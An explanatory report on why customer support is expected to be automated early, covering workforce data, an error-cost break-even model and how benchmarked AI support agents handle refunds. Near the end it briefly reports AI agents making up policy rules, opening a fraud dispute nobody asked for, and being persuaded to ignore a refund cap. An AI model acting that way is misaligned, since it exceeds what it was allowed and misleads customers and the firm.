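# Low-liability routine work and AI automation: the case of customer support

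## What is customer support work, and why is it expected to be automated early?

Customer support is the work of answering questions and complaints from customers and prospective customers. An airline passenger phones to change a flight, a shopper asks where a parcel is, or a small-business owner cannot log in to her accounting software. The support worker finds out what is wrong and either fixes it or explains why it can't be fixed. Until recently, people handled all but the simplest requests, which machines have handled over the phone for decades. Many executives and investors now expect artificial intelligence (AI) to take over most of the remaining work, earlier than in almost any other office job. A common explanation is that the work is routine and mistakes cost little.

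Call centres have long called their staff "agents", and software companies now use the same word for programs. To avoid confusion, this report uses *support worker* for a person who answers customers' questions and complaints. An *AI assistant* suggests replies or solutions to a support worker, who decides what to send. An *AI support agent* talks to the customer directly and can take actions such as issuing a refund.

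### The work

Requests reach a company by phone, chat and email, and the channel changes the job. A phone call takes all of one worker's attention, while in chat a worker can hold several conversations at once. Email doesn't need an immediate reply. In *Telephone Call Centers*, a tutorial on how call centers run, Gans, Koole and Mandelbaum (2003) thought this could make email much cheaper than the phone if a firm standardized and managed it well.

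Many customer requests concern the same few things, such as where an order is, how to get a refund, a forgotten password or a bill that looks wrong. *Customer Service Representatives*, a page on the US careers site MyFuture, describes people who give "basic or scripted information in response to routine inquiries". Workers often follow an actual script. A refund procedure might require the worker to look up the order, check that the customer bought the item in the last thirty days, refund the money if the price is below some limit, and ask a supervisor if it is above.

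Other requests need more thought. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023) studied workers who answered small American businesses' technical questions by chat. Their conversations averaged 40 minutes, and the workers spent much of that time working out what the problem was. When a customer can't log in, for example, the worker has to think of the usual causes and try the most likely fix first, such as turning off caps lock, while keeping the customer happy.

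Larger operations therefore work in tiers. First-tier workers take every incoming request and settle those the written procedures cover. They pass the rest to specialists, who may know one product in depth or have the authority to make exceptions, and a hard case can pass through several tiers before it is solved. Some centres have no tiers. Gans and colleagues note that where the work needs little skill, a centre may train everyone to take every kind of call in order of arrival. Where an AI support agent takes requests first, *escalation* means passing a request from the AI to a support worker.

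### The people who do it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives* puts the number of customer service jobs in the United States at 2,666,000 in 2025, the newest official figure. The Economist's *Workplace automation lessons from the frontiers of AI adoption*, from late 2025, puts it at three million, which is somewhat high. Either way, it is one of the ten largest occupations in the country. The mean salary was $46,590 in May 2025, compared with $69,770 for all occupations, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026). Employers typically ask for a high school diploma and train new staff briefly on the job.

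The official occupation covers only part of customer support work. It excludes people whose main duty is technical support, so an American doing the job that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied would probably not be counted in it. It also excludes people who serve American customers from abroad. The software company in that study employed some of its support workers directly and others through outside firms, and most worked in offices in the Philippines. In a later version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2024) add that many such workers work night shifts to match US business hours and that they often face hostile customers.

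Outsourcing on this scale makes support an export industry. Sellers (2026), in *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*, cites a trade association's figure of about 1.9 million outsourcing workers in the Philippines at the end of 2025, though that total covers back-office work as well as support. Sellers also cites the analyst firm Cavell's estimate of 15.3 million contact-centre workers worldwide. ("Contact centre" is the newer name for a call centre that also handles chat and email.) According to industry estimates in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' paper, 60 percent of contact-centre workers leave each year, and each departure costs the firm between $10,000 and $20,000.

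### How managers measure it

Capacity, mostly staff, accounts for 60 to 70 percent of a call centre's operating expenses, according to Gans and colleagues, so managers track time in seconds. In the best-run large centres of the early 2000s, workers were busy 90 to 95 percent of the time, about half of callers got through immediately, and at most 1 or 2 percent hung up while waiting.

The company that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied used three standard industry measures. Average handle time is how long a worker takes to finish a chat. The resolution rate is the share of conversations in which the worker solves the problem. The net promoter score comes from a survey of randomly selected customers after their chats, and is the percentage who would recommend the worker minus the percentage who would not.

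Judging workers by handle time alone would reward them for getting rid of people quickly. A useful check is the *repeat contact*, in which a customer comes back with the same problem, a sign that nobody solved it the first time.

For an AI support agent, the *resolution rate* is the share of requests it settles without a support worker. *Containment* is a looser measure, the share of requests that never reach a support worker, whether or not the customer got what she needed. A customer who gives up and closes the chat window counts as contained. Containment can be much higher than the resolution rate for the same system, so a company that wants to look good has a reason to quote containment.

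### From phone menus to AI support agents

The phone menu ("press 1 for flight status") runs on an interactive voice response unit, a computer that takes key presses or spoken words and reads out an account balance or a departure time. Gans and colleagues reported in 2003 that in many banks' call centres these machines handled roughly 80 percent of calls from start to finish. Much of today's support work is therefore what remained after an earlier round of automation, which forecasters expected to continue. MyFuture's page still carries a projection that employment would shrink by 2 percent between 2019 and 2029 because phone menus, websites and mobile apps let customers do simple things themselves.

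Rule-based chatbots worked like phone menus for typed messages. A designer writes a tree of questions and answers, and the program matches keywords in the customer's message to one of the branches. This works as long as customers ask questions the designer expected, in roughly the expected words. In September 2018, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2018) still told job seekers that people outperformed machines at customer service.

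Large language models, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, do not need such a tree. They learn to predict the next word by training on an enormous body of text, and a company can then train them further on its own records so that they learn from examples what a good reply looks like. The AI assistant in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study used GPT-3, an early model from OpenAI. It followed each chat and suggested replies, which the worker could send, edit or ignore. An AI support agent uses similar technology without a worker in between. It reads the message, writes the reply and, if the company allows it, changes the order or pays the refund.

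Economists call it *augmentation* when AI helps a person do a task, as the assistant does, and *automation* when AI does the task in the person's place.

### Automating a task and automating a job

Both of those definitions concern tasks. In its review of automation forecasts, the research organisation Epoch AI uses the economist David Autor's definition of a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". Resetting a password is one of the many tasks that make up a support worker's job.

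*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) sets out the model that economists commonly use, in which a firm gives each task to a worker or a machine, whichever costs less. As AI gets better or cheaper, more tasks move to machines, but the firm still needs every task done, including those that have not moved.

Suppose ten people staff a help desk and spend a fifth of their time resetting passwords. If a program takes over that task, no one's whole job is automated, because each person still has the other four fifths of their work. Eight people could now do the old amount of work, so the company may let two go. It may instead keep all ten and answer faster, or find that faster answers lead more customers to write in. The outcome depends on the firm and its customers, not just on whether a program can reset passwords.

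A further complication is whether the tasks can be separated at all. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that "labor markets price jobs, not tasks", and that the effect of AI depends on how hard it is to split a task off from the rest of the job. They call a job a weak bundle when this is easy. Garicano's example, in the Silicon Continent newsletter essay *The task is not the job*, is the travel agent. Online booking took over searching and ticketing, and employment in the trade is now more than 60 percent below its peak around 2000. The agents who stayed moved into planning elaborate trips, and their average pay rose from 87 to 99 percent of the private-sector average.

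Support may be a stronger bundle of tasks than it looks. A customer may call about what sounds like a small bug when something is badly wrong with her account, and nobody could have sorted that call in advance as easy or hard. Yanhui Wu, one of the paper's three authors, spent time with a leading customer service firm in Hangzhou, China, that had used its own specialised AI model for two years. A senior manager there said that separating routine tasks from delicate ones would cost too much because it would mean constantly switching between AI and people. One manager's opinion is weak evidence, but a list of automatable tasks leaves out this switching cost.

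Such lists are the basis of most estimates of *exposure*, meaning how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. One well-known method, which Epoch AI describes, rates each task by whether a system like ChatGPT could at least double the speed of doing it. Support tends to look exposed on these measures. However, *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* (2026) cautions that an exposure score does not establish whether a firm will adopt the technology or hand over a particular task, or whether any worker will lose a job.

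### The prediction

The best-known forecast comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. In June 2023 he said that the AI systems of the day were "not very good at all at doing whole jobs" but "very good at doing tasks" (Fortune, 2023).

Two years later, Altman went much further. At a conference on bank regulation in July 2025, a Deutsche Bank economist asked him where AI would eliminate jobs and where it would create them. Altman answered that some areas were "just like totally, totally gone" and gave customer support as his example, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). He recalled the old experience of phone trees, long holds and four different people who each do the wrong thing. An AI, he said, answers at once, can do everything that a company's support staff could do, and "does not make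 mistakes". When you call, he said, "you're going to be talking to an AI, and that's fine."

Altman sells this technology, and earlier in the same conversation he had said of AI and jobs that "no one knows what happens next". He has still stood by his forecast for support. That September he told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that many people who do support by phone or computer "will lose their jobs", and that the work would be "better done by an AI" (Roche, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Now Claims AI Will Take Customer Service Jobs*).

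In May 2026 Altman softened his general view of AI and jobs, saying his company had been "pretty wrong on the social and economic implications" of AI and that he was "delighted to be wrong", according to CX Today's *Sam Altman Softens Stance on AI Replacing Jobs*. His view of customer support changed little, though Sellers treats the remarks as a reversal. The Next Web's *Sam Altman says an AI jobs apocalypse is unlikely* reports that he doubted employment would collapse across the economy but still expected customer support, among a few other kinds of work, to largely disappear.

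Investors and managers have acted on similar expectations. The share price of Teleperformance, a French company that runs support for other firms, fell by three quarters from the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022 to late 2025, The Economist reported. In a survey by the research firm Gartner, 85 percent of customer-service managers planned to experiment with AI in 2025.

### The reasons people give

One reason customer support is expected to be automated early is that its errors cost little. The *cost of an error* is the money a firm loses when a request is handled wrongly, through refunds, repeat contacts, lost customers, fines or damages. *Liability* is the part of that cost which law or contract forces the firm to bear. If a program tells a shopper that her parcel will arrive on Tuesday and it arrives on Wednesday, she may write in again, but usually nothing worse happens, whereas a wrong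 medical diagnosis can kill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that language models produce false information unpredictably, and that this raises concern above all where the stakes are high, which would make low-stakes work the natural place to start. Altman also distinguished support from medicine, but on different grounds. He thought that ChatGPT was a better diagnostician than most doctors, yet he still wanted a human doctor.

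Firms have also written down much of the work, so a new employee can learn the job quickly and a program can follow the same procedures. CX Today reports that Altman singled out support because so many of its interactions are structured and repeatable. Gartner's Kabeh Vaziri, quoted in The Economist, calls the tasks "context-light", meaning that workers do not need a deep understanding of the company.

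Companies also have years of recorded chats and calls, which show which replies solved a problem and which did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a support conversation as a series of pattern-matching problems, where the aim is to find the sequence of steps that usually works. A large stock of solved and unsolved cases is good material for learning those steps. Supervisors can also check afterwards whether the problem went away and how satisfied the customer was. The Economist points out that computer programming, the other occupation where AI spread early, has the same two advantages, since programmers have huge archives of code and can test whether new code runs.

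Finally, the occupation is large enough to justify the expense of automating it. A supplier that builds a good AI support agent can adapt it for thousands of companies, because nearly every industry employs people to do this work. In the United States alone, 2.7 million jobs at the mean salary come to roughly $124 billion a year in wages.

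## Why would tasks with cheap errors be automated first?

Suppose a company can send a customer's request to either a support worker or an AI support agent, and cares only about money. It will pick whichever costs less, including the expected cost of mistakes. The argument that cheap errors make automation more likely rests on this comparison. A little algebra shows why the argument works and when it fails.

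### The firm's choice

Let w be the cost of a support worker's time on one request. Workers get a share e_H of requests wrong, and each error costs the firm L. A request that goes to a worker therefore costs, on average,

w + e_H·L

An AI support agent costs c for every request it receives, including those it can't settle. Its resolution rate is r, so it settles a share r of requests and escalates the rest. An escalated request takes longer than it would have if the customer had reached a worker straight away, because the worker has to read what has already happened and may have to placate someone who has explained the problem once. Call this extra time d, so that d = 0.2 means 20 percent longer. Of the requests that the AI settles, it gets a share e_A wrong. The average cost per request is then

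c + (1−r)(1+d)w + r·e_A·L + (1−r)·e_H·L

The four terms are the AI bill, the workers' time on escalated requests, the AI's errors and the workers' errors. Subtract this total from the cost of using workers alone, and the firm's saving per request is

rw − (1−r)dw − c − r(e_A − e_H)L

The firm saves the labour that the AI replaces (rw), but loses the extra time on escalations, the AI bill and the cost of any additional errors. Only the last term contains L. If the AI makes more mistakes than people do, the saving shrinks as errors get more expensive, and it reaches zero at

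L* = [rw − (1−r)dw − c] / [r(e_A − e_H)]

The *break-even error cost*, L*, is the cost of a mistake at which using AI and using a person are equally expensive for the firm. A firm that sorted its requests by what a mistake would cost would give the AI those below L* and keep people on the rest. As AI gets cheaper or more accurate, L* rises and more requests fall below it, so we would expect tasks with cheap errors to be automated first.

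In an invented example (the next section has real prices and resolution rates), a worker's time costs $6 per request and the AI costs $1. The AI resolves half of the requests and escalates the rest to workers, who take 20 percent longer on them than on other requests. Workers get 3 percent of requests wrong, and the AI gets 6 percent wrong. Workers alone would cost $600 for 100 requests. With the AI, the firm pays $100 for the AI and $360 for workers to handle the 50 escalated requests, so it saves $140. But the AI makes three errors on the 50 requests it resolves, where workers would have made one and a half. The firm comes out ahead as long as each of the one and a half extra errors costs less than about $93.

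The same calculation for other resolution rates, and for a more accurate AI, gives these results:

| Resolution rate | Saving per request if errors cost nothing | Break-even error cost, AI gets 6% wrong | Break-even error cost, AI gets 4% wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$0.04 | AI never pays | AI never pays |
| 50% | $1.40 | $93 | $280 |
| 80% | $3.56 | $148 | $445 |
| 100% | $5.00 | $167 | $500 |

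If the AI resolves less than about 31 percent of requests, it saves nothing even if errors cost nothing, because the firm pays for the AI on every request and loses time on every escalation. Above that rate, the break-even error cost depends more on accuracy than on the resolution rate. Raising the resolution rate from 50 to 80 percent increases the break-even error cost by about 60 percent, while cutting the AI's error rate from 6 to 4 percent triples it.

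The break-even error cost also depends heavily on wages. If the firm already pays only $3 per request, perhaps because it has moved the work abroad, the break-even drops to about $13 at a 50 percent resolution rate. The firm saves cash only if it cuts hours or avoids hiring.

The example probably makes the AI look better than it should, because it assumes that workers make errors at the same rate on every request. The AI tends to settle the easy requests, which people seldom get wrong. Suppose workers err on 1 percent of the easy half and 5 percent of the hard half, which still averages 3 percent. The AI's 6 percent now compares with 1 percent, and the break-even error cost falls from $93 to $56. So a firm that compares the AI's error rate with its workers' overall error rate will automate some requests that it should have left to workers.

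### When the AI makes no more errors than people

If e_A equals e_H, the cost of an error, L, no longer affects the choice. If the AI makes fewer errors than people at a task, every extra dollar of L makes automation more attractive. Neither case has a maximum L above which automation stops being worthwhile. The prediction that tasks with cheap errors will be automated first therefore applies only while AI is less reliable than the people it would replace.

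Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb (2022), in *Prediction Machines, Insurance, and Protection*, get a similar result from a different starting point. They compare AI with a fixed rule, where a firm does the same thing every time because it can't tell which situation it is in. A shop that refunds every small claim without asking questions follows a rule of this kind. It could instead use AI to predict which claims are honest. In their basic model the switch pays if

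(accuracy of the prediction − accuracy of the rule) × (loss from acting wrongly) ≥ cost of using the prediction

Suppose refunding every claim is the right decision 90 percent of the time, an AI decides correctly 95 percent of the time, and each AI prediction costs $1. The AI then prevents five mistakes per 100 claims for $100, so it is worth using only if a mistake costs at least $20. Below that threshold automation is not worthwhile, and for a $10 claim the shop should keep refunding everyone. The paper also shows that a firm gains less from AI if it already has good ways to limit the damage from mistakes or make problems less common.

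This model assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally bad, and the result changes when they aren't. Suppose a customer wants to change the email address on her account. If the firm always asks for proof of identity, the worst it does is annoy honest people. If it lets an AI judge who is honest and waive the check, it will sooner or later hand an account to a thief. Agrawal and colleagues prove that when a rule always avoids the worse mistake and AI prediction sometimes leads to it, the return to adopting AI falls as that mistake becomes more harmful.

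The economist Timothy Bresnahan contrasts Amazon's use of AI with Facebook's. Amazon relies on AI to recommend products because a bad recommendation may lose a sale but probably won't lose the customer. Facebook employs a large staff of moderators alongside its AI, since wrongly letting an offensive post through may drive users away or cause a scandal. For a support department, this suggests sorting actions, as well as requests, by how much harm an error could do. A firm might let an AI explain the refund policy to anyone but not let it issue refunds over $50.

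### What the formula takes as given

The formula uses one number, L, for the cost of an error, which obscures the different kinds of loss an error can cause. *The Human-AI Substitution Principle* makes a more general comparison, in which AI is the cheaper choice only if its cost plus its weighted risk is less than the same sum for a person. The paper divides AI's risk into reliability, legal compliance, and reputation, and suggests that reputation may weigh most in customer service. A wrongly paid refund is a small loss, but a screenshot of an absurd reply may cause a larger one if it spreads online. A firm that counted only refunds when it estimated L would set its ceiling too high.

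The paper also proves that a slight change in cost across the threshold switches the cheapest choice between giving the AI none of a task and giving it all. In the invented example, the firm should automate a type of request whose errors cost $92 but not one whose errors cost $94. Real firms are unlikely to switch so abruptly. The result depends on costs that rise in a straight line, and the paper says that switching costs and differences between tasks could make replacement gradual. It also assumes the risks, with no theory of how courts or monitoring produce them, so a manager can't use the model to work out her L.

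The resolution rate also depends on how much the firm spends on the AI. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models a firm that starts with a general-purpose AI and improves it for the task with more data, more computation or a larger model. Each round of spending buys a smaller improvement than the one before, so a nearly perfect system may be extremely expensive even when a good one is fairly cheap. The firm stops when the next improvement would cost more than the labour it saves, and people do the remaining work.

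Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of uncertainty, to estimate how much labour an imperfect AI saves. If a worker has to find which of eight equally likely faults has locked a customer out, three yes-or-no questions are enough, because each answer halves the list. If the AI narrows the eight faults to two, the worker needs only one question, so in this model the AI saves two thirds of the worker's time. The assumption that people's time rises in proportion to uncertainty is based on psychological experiments with quick choices and reading, and it may not hold for a 40-minute chat with an angry customer.

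In one economic model, automating part of a task is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, not just a stage on the way to automating all of it. In customer support, an AI would then handle the common requests while people kept handling the rest for a long time. This conclusion depends on how fast the cost of accuracy falls, and the model holds that rate fixed.

In this model, the firm has to reach the accuracy that people typically achieve, regardless of what a mistake costs. Cheap errors could still matter indirectly, because people may tolerate more mistakes in low-stakes work, and a lower standard is much cheaper for an AI to meet.

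The extra time on escalations and the AI's error rate also vary. *Operating Imperfect AI* (Wang and Rachev, 2026) models a firm whose AI scores each case for risk and passes the riskiest to a limited team of people. Every case passed on delays all the cases behind it, so an escalation adds more total delay when the queue is long. The AI's reliability also changes as new cases stop resembling the ones it learned from, a problem known as drift. The best policy in the model is to let the AI keep more doubtful cases when the queue grows and to send more of them to people when the AI gets worse.

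These two pieces of advice conflict when both things happen at once. An airline whose AI works well in an ordinary week may face a storm that cancels half its flights. Thousands of customers then write in with problems the AI has rarely seen, so its error rate and the queue for a human agent rise at the same time. Wang and Rachev show that past a certain combination of volume and drift, no escalation policy keeps errors within the firm's limits without the queue growing forever. A break-even error cost calculated from an ordinary week's figures would be far too high for that day.

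### Who bears the harm

L is what an error costs the firm, but the customer may lose much more. If, with the same invented figures and a resolution rate of 50 percent, an error costs the customer $500 and 10 percent of that reaches the firm through refunds, complaints and lost business, the firm's L is $50, well below its ceiling of $93.

Handing requests to the AI adds 1.5 errors per 100 requests. Each extra error costs the firm $50 and its customers $450, which comes to $0.75 and $6.75 per request. The firm saves $1.40 per request on labour, so it gains $0.65 and has a financial incentive to automate, even though the firm and its customers together lose $6.10 per request.

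The firm would keep its support workers if it had to pay for more than about 19 percent of the $500 harm. Its decision therefore depends heavily on how much of the harm it bears. That is partly up to the courts, as a later section discusses.

The sum leaves out what customers might gain. Someone who gets an answer at midnight instead of waiting until Monday is better off, and if the average customer valued the faster service at more than $6.10, the AI would be worth having after all. Competition might also push the firm to pass on some of its savings through lower prices. And customers already bear most of the losses from mistakes made by people, so if the AI made fewer mistakes than the support workers, the firm would get only part of the benefit and might keep its workers longer than would be best for everyone.

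In *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match people at most kinds of work), Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) build a theory of the whole economy around this kind of gap. In their account, firms that use AI without checking its output keep the gains and leave others with the risk. They call this the "Trojan Horse" externality (a cost that falls on someone other than the person who causes it). They argue that strict liability or insurance premiums would push firms to spend more on checking. In the formula, these measures raise L, so the firm either keeps more requests with people or pays for a more accurate AI.

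"Cheap errors" can therefore mean two things. An error may do little harm, as when a parcel arrives a day late, or it may cost the firm little because the customer can't prove what she was told or has nowhere else to go. The formula gives the same answer in both cases, so if firms follow it, the first tasks they automate will include some where errors do real damage to people who can't make the firm pay.

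### Other predictions of what goes first

Routine work and work with cheap errors are different things, though people often conflate them. Gao and Huang (2026) tried to separate them in *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability*. They had four AI models rate 2,087 work activities from a US government database, once for whether AI could do the activity alone and once for how bad a failure would be, from 1 (minor inefficiency) to 5 (injury or death). They then combined the ratings into a score for each occupation. A severe risk of litigation caps an activity's score at 0.3, and a risk of injury sets it to zero.

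By this measure, data scientists are among the most exposed workers, at about 0.70, even though their work is hardly routine. Their mistakes rarely injure anyone or lead directly to a lawsuit. This would suggest that support work is an early target because its errors have minor consequences, not because it is repetitive, and that some well-paid desk work is just as open to AI.

The ranking isn't evidence that firms behave this way, though, because Gao and Huang chose the caps, so dangerous jobs were bound to rank as safe from automation. The caps apply even to an activity where AI makes fewer errors than people. Gao and Huang also asked 31 human experts to rate a sample of the activities. On those where the AI models disagreed most, the managers and risk specialists rated the risk at 2.86 on average, compared with 2.51 for the models. If managers like these make the decision, firms may automate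 more slowly than a calculation based on actual losses would suggest.

Another possible factor is how easily someone can check the work. In Catalini and colleagues' model, the cost of checking a task is the checker's wage, multiplied by the time it takes to find out whether the work was right and divided by the checker's experience. Waiting adds to the cost because someone is answerable for an error until it surfaces. Automation is safe when AI can do a task cheaply and a person can afford to check it. The problem is that firms also have an incentive to automate tasks that AI does cheaply but nobody can afford to check.

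The paper suggests that this is why the first popular uses of AI were chat, images and short pieces of code, where a person can judge the result in seconds. Customer support fits this pattern only in part. A customer knows at once whether a password reset worked. But if an AI wrongly tells her that the warranty covers a repair, the mistake may go unnoticed for months. The person reading the answer is usually the customer, who may not spot the error because she didn't know the answer herself.

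The checking rule and the error-cost rule give different predictions for a warranty claim on a $40 toaster. A mistake there costs almost nothing, so the error-cost rule predicts early automation, while the checking rule predicts later automation. The predictions are reversed for banking software, where a bug could cost millions but the bank can test the code before using it. The checking rule seems to fit programming better, since AI spread early there.

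Even so, the formula can account for much of the checking rule. If a quick check catches half of the AI's errors before they reach the customer, the AI's error rate falls from 6 percent to 3 percent, the same as the workers', and L no longer has a ceiling. The firm only has to add the cost of the check to c. Catalini and colleagues warn against using a second AI for this check, since it is likely to miss the same mistakes as the first.

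Alex Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, emphasizes how many tasks a job contains. If a firm spends $10 million to automate the last task that still needs a person, it can stop paying the wage. If 19 other tasks remain, the firm still has to employ someone to do them, so the same $10 million saves much less. Firms should therefore work hardest at automating jobs with few tasks.

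Imas draws on the O-ring model, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. The model treats a product's quality as the quality of each task multiplied together, so one bad step can ruin the rest. If a worker does ten tasks at 95 percent quality, the product is only about 60 percent as good as it could be. If a machine takes over some of the tasks, the worker has more time to do the others well, which can raise her value to the firm. Whether the firm then hires more people or fewer depends on how much more customers buy when the price falls.

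Imas gives long-haul trucking as an example of a job at risk. About three million Americans drive trucks, and nearly all of a long-haul driver's work is driving. If tasks with less harmful errors are automated first, trucking should be among the last jobs to go, since a mistake with a loaded truck can kill. But that reasoning holds only while self-driving trucks are less safe than human drivers. If the trucks crash less often, the severity of crashes becomes a reason to automate, and the narrowness of the job makes the investment worthwhile.

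Some support jobs involve more tasks than others. A worker who only tells people where their parcels are has a narrow job, while the technical support workers described earlier must diagnose a fault and keep an anxious customer calm at the same time.

Scale may matter more than either of these. Building an AI system for a task costs a lot up front, however often the firm uses it. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* illustrates this with a bakery. Five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, spend about 6 percent of their time checking the quality of their ingredients. A camera system that did this would save about $14,000 a year, far less than it would cost. A large industrial bakery might save more than the same system costs. The paper calls the point at which the machine becomes cheaper the minimum viable scale.

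Their estimates are for computer vision, AI that interprets images. They found that if each firm built its own system, automation would be worth its cost for only 23 percent of the work exposed to computer vision, measured by wages. If suppliers sold shared systems to whole industries at competitive prices, the figure could reach 88 percent. A later model by Li and colleagues, which allows for partial automation, puts the share for single firms at about 11 percent. None of these figures is for customer support, and all of them depend on AI prices, which have been falling.

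The AI's cost per request, c, falls as a firm handles more requests. Suppose an AI support agent costs $500,000 a year to build and maintain, plus 50 cents per request. A firm with a million requests a year pays $1 per request, as in the earlier example. A firm with 100,000 pays $5.50 and loses money on the AI even if errors cost nothing. At a resolution rate of 50 percent, a firm needs about 263,000 requests a year to break even if errors cost nothing, and about 435,000 if each costs $50. Cheaper errors therefore let smaller firms automate profitably.

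A task's volume can also matter more than the harm its errors cause. Banks let algorithms approve or refuse card payments because staff could not check so many in time, even though a mistake can let a thief take money or leave a customer unable to pay. A small shop may go on answering its own email for years, although errors in the replies would do little harm. If suppliers can sell one AI support agent to thousands of small shops, low volume will no longer protect that work from automation.

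All these rules, including the error-cost rule, assume that a firm can decide separately whether to automate each task. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) argue in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* that it often can't. In their model, a job is a sequence of steps, and AI can do several in a row before a person checks the result. The check costs the same however many steps it covers. If a person does a step in the middle, someone has to check the AI's work twice. It can therefore be cheaper to let the AI do a step that a person would do better, as long as the AI is fairly reliable at it.

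Consider a refund in which the AI looks up the order, decides whether the policy allows an exception, and then calculates the payment. Mistakes cost most in the second step, so a firm that assigned each step separately would give that decision to a person. Suppose each check of the AI's work costs $1 and the person's decision costs $1.50. If a person decides, the firm has to check the AI's work both before and after the decision, for a total of $3.50. If the AI does all three steps, the firm pays $1 for a single check, plus whatever it loses from the AI's bad decisions. If those losses average less than $2.50 per refund, the firm saves money by giving the AI all three steps, including the one where mistakes cost most.

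Demirer and colleagues find some support for this in data on how people use AI. Within an occupation, the steps that AI performs tend to be consecutive. In occupations where the AI-suitable steps are scattered, people use AI for fewer of them than in occupations where those steps are close together. AI is also more likely to perform a given step in an occupation where it performs the neighbouring steps. The evidence is indirect because the researchers used a language model to infer the order of steps in each occupation, but their theory predicts all three patterns.

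The manager in Hangzhou described the same kind of cost when saying it was too expensive to keep switching between AI and people. To avoid that cost, a company may leave a whole request with a person, including the easy parts, or leave it all with the AI, including the part where a mistake would be expensive.

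## How does an AI support agent handle a request, and how reliable is it?

An AI support agent combines a language model with *tools*, small programs that read or change the firm's records. The firm gives the model written instructions, usually including its rules on refunds and exchanges. After each customer message or tool result, the model either replies to the customer or calls a tool, until the conversation ends.

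Companies seldom publish their tools and instructions. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) includes both for an invented online shop. Researchers at Sierra, a company that sells AI support agents, built the shop to test such systems. One of the test cases shows what a simple refund involves.

### One refund, step by step

Mei Davis, a customer played by another language model, wants to return a water bottle and swap a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for the cheapest versions. She is in debt, sad and does not want to type much.

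When a customer makes two requests at once, an AI can easily deal with one and forget the other. Yao and colleagues read 36 conversations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o, then the best model on the test, had failed. In 19 percent of them, it had handled only part of the request. One customer wanted a wrong address corrected on every order, but the AI stopped after checking one order.

Before opening Mei's account, the AI has to check who she is. The shop's tools find a customer by email address, or by name and postcode. A search with a misspelt name finds nobody, so the check can lock out an honest customer. It could also let in a stranger who knows Mei's name and postcode.

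The AI then has to apply the shop's policy. A customer can return or exchange items from a delivered order only once, so the AI has to tell Mei she can't do both and ask which she prefers. This shop's rules are short enough for the model to read in full before every conversation. A large company's rules may fill hundreds of documents, which the AI has to search during the conversation. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented bank with 698 documents, and the average case draws on about 19 of them. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the bank to freeze a card, but the rules for that card and its recent transactions require the bank to cancel it instead. An AI that finds no rule might make one up, as happened at companies covered in a later section.

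Models can often handle requests using common sense, without a firm's written rules. When Yao and colleagues deleted the rules from GPT-4o's instructions, its score for the shop fell only from 61 to 57 percent. For an invented airline, where the baggage allowance depends on membership tier and cabin, it fell from 33 to 11 percent. Policy mistakes are therefore most likely where a firm's rules differ from what a sensible outsider would guess.

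Mei also wants to know how much she would save either way. The order record gives the price of the bottle, $54.04. For the exchange, the AI has to look up the other versions of the bed and the chair, find the cheapest of each and add up the differences, which come to $41.64. More than half of GPT-4o's failures were mistakes with details like these. In one case, a customer wanted a less bright lamp, preferably with a mains adapter, and the AI picked the wrong one.

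The return saves more, so the AI calls the return tool with the order number, the item number and the card to refund. Some tools catch mistakes. The shop's exchange tool, for instance, gives an error if the order hasn't arrived yet. Other rules are followed only if the model applies them correctly. The airline's booking tool charges for however many bags the AI enters, even if the passenger could have taken them free.

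An action can also go wrong even when the AI has entered everything correctly. Sometimes a firm's system makes a change but takes so long to confirm it that the AI receives an error. *τ^τ-Bench* (Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) included this fault in some of its tests. One AI support agent told a customer that a booking had not gone through when it had. With a refund, an AI that tried again might pay the customer twice.

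An agent's reply can do damage even if the agent has not moved any money. GPT-4o sometimes left out a tracking number the customer had asked for or gave a wrong total, and a customer who is told the wrong price may cancel an order as a result.

If Mei has nothing else to ask, the conversation ends. If the AI can't help, it can call a tool that transfers her to a support worker. Escalating too readily wastes workers' time, while escalating too late keeps her talking to an AI that can't help (a later section describes an experiment on escalation at Alibaba). According to Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a page on the bank test, when a customer became frustrated, the stronger models searched the documents again to find the right procedure for a transfer, while weaker ones kept to their original plan. Some models did more than they were asked, such as opening a fraud dispute for a customer who had only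 requested a new card.

### Making mistakes cheaper

A firm can try to make its AI more accurate, or it can accept that some mistakes will happen and make each one cost less. The second approach brings more requests below the break-even error cost.

The simplest limit is a refund cap. If the AI can refund at most $50 and has to pass larger claims to a support worker, no single mistaken payment costs more than $50. The refund tool should enforce the cap, because a persistent customer may persuade the model to ignore one that appears only in its written instructions. A cap on each refund doesn't limit the number of refunds, and many customers may use the same trick if someone posts it online. A limit on the daily total would help. Neither limit helps customers whom the AI wrongly refuses a refund, because those refusals cause the firm no immediate loss.

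Confirmation steps help catch misunderstandings. In the invented shop, the AI must describe the change and get the customer's agreement before making it, so Mei has a chance to object if the AI is about to return the chair. But customers can only catch mistakes they can see. The simulated customer who wanted a dimmer lamp agreed to the wrong one without checking its features.

Firms can also favour actions that are easy to undo. Freezing a bank card is easier to reverse than cancelling it. The shop's return tool sets the order's status to "return requested", and a firm that pays only when the bottle is back in its warehouse has some days to notice an error. Programmers can also attach a unique number to each request, so that if a change times out and the agent tries again, the firm's system detects the repeat and doesn't carry it out twice. In the tests by Shi, Dhandhania and colleagues,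 AI support agents that used this number and then checked the booking's status recovered bookings that others lost track of.

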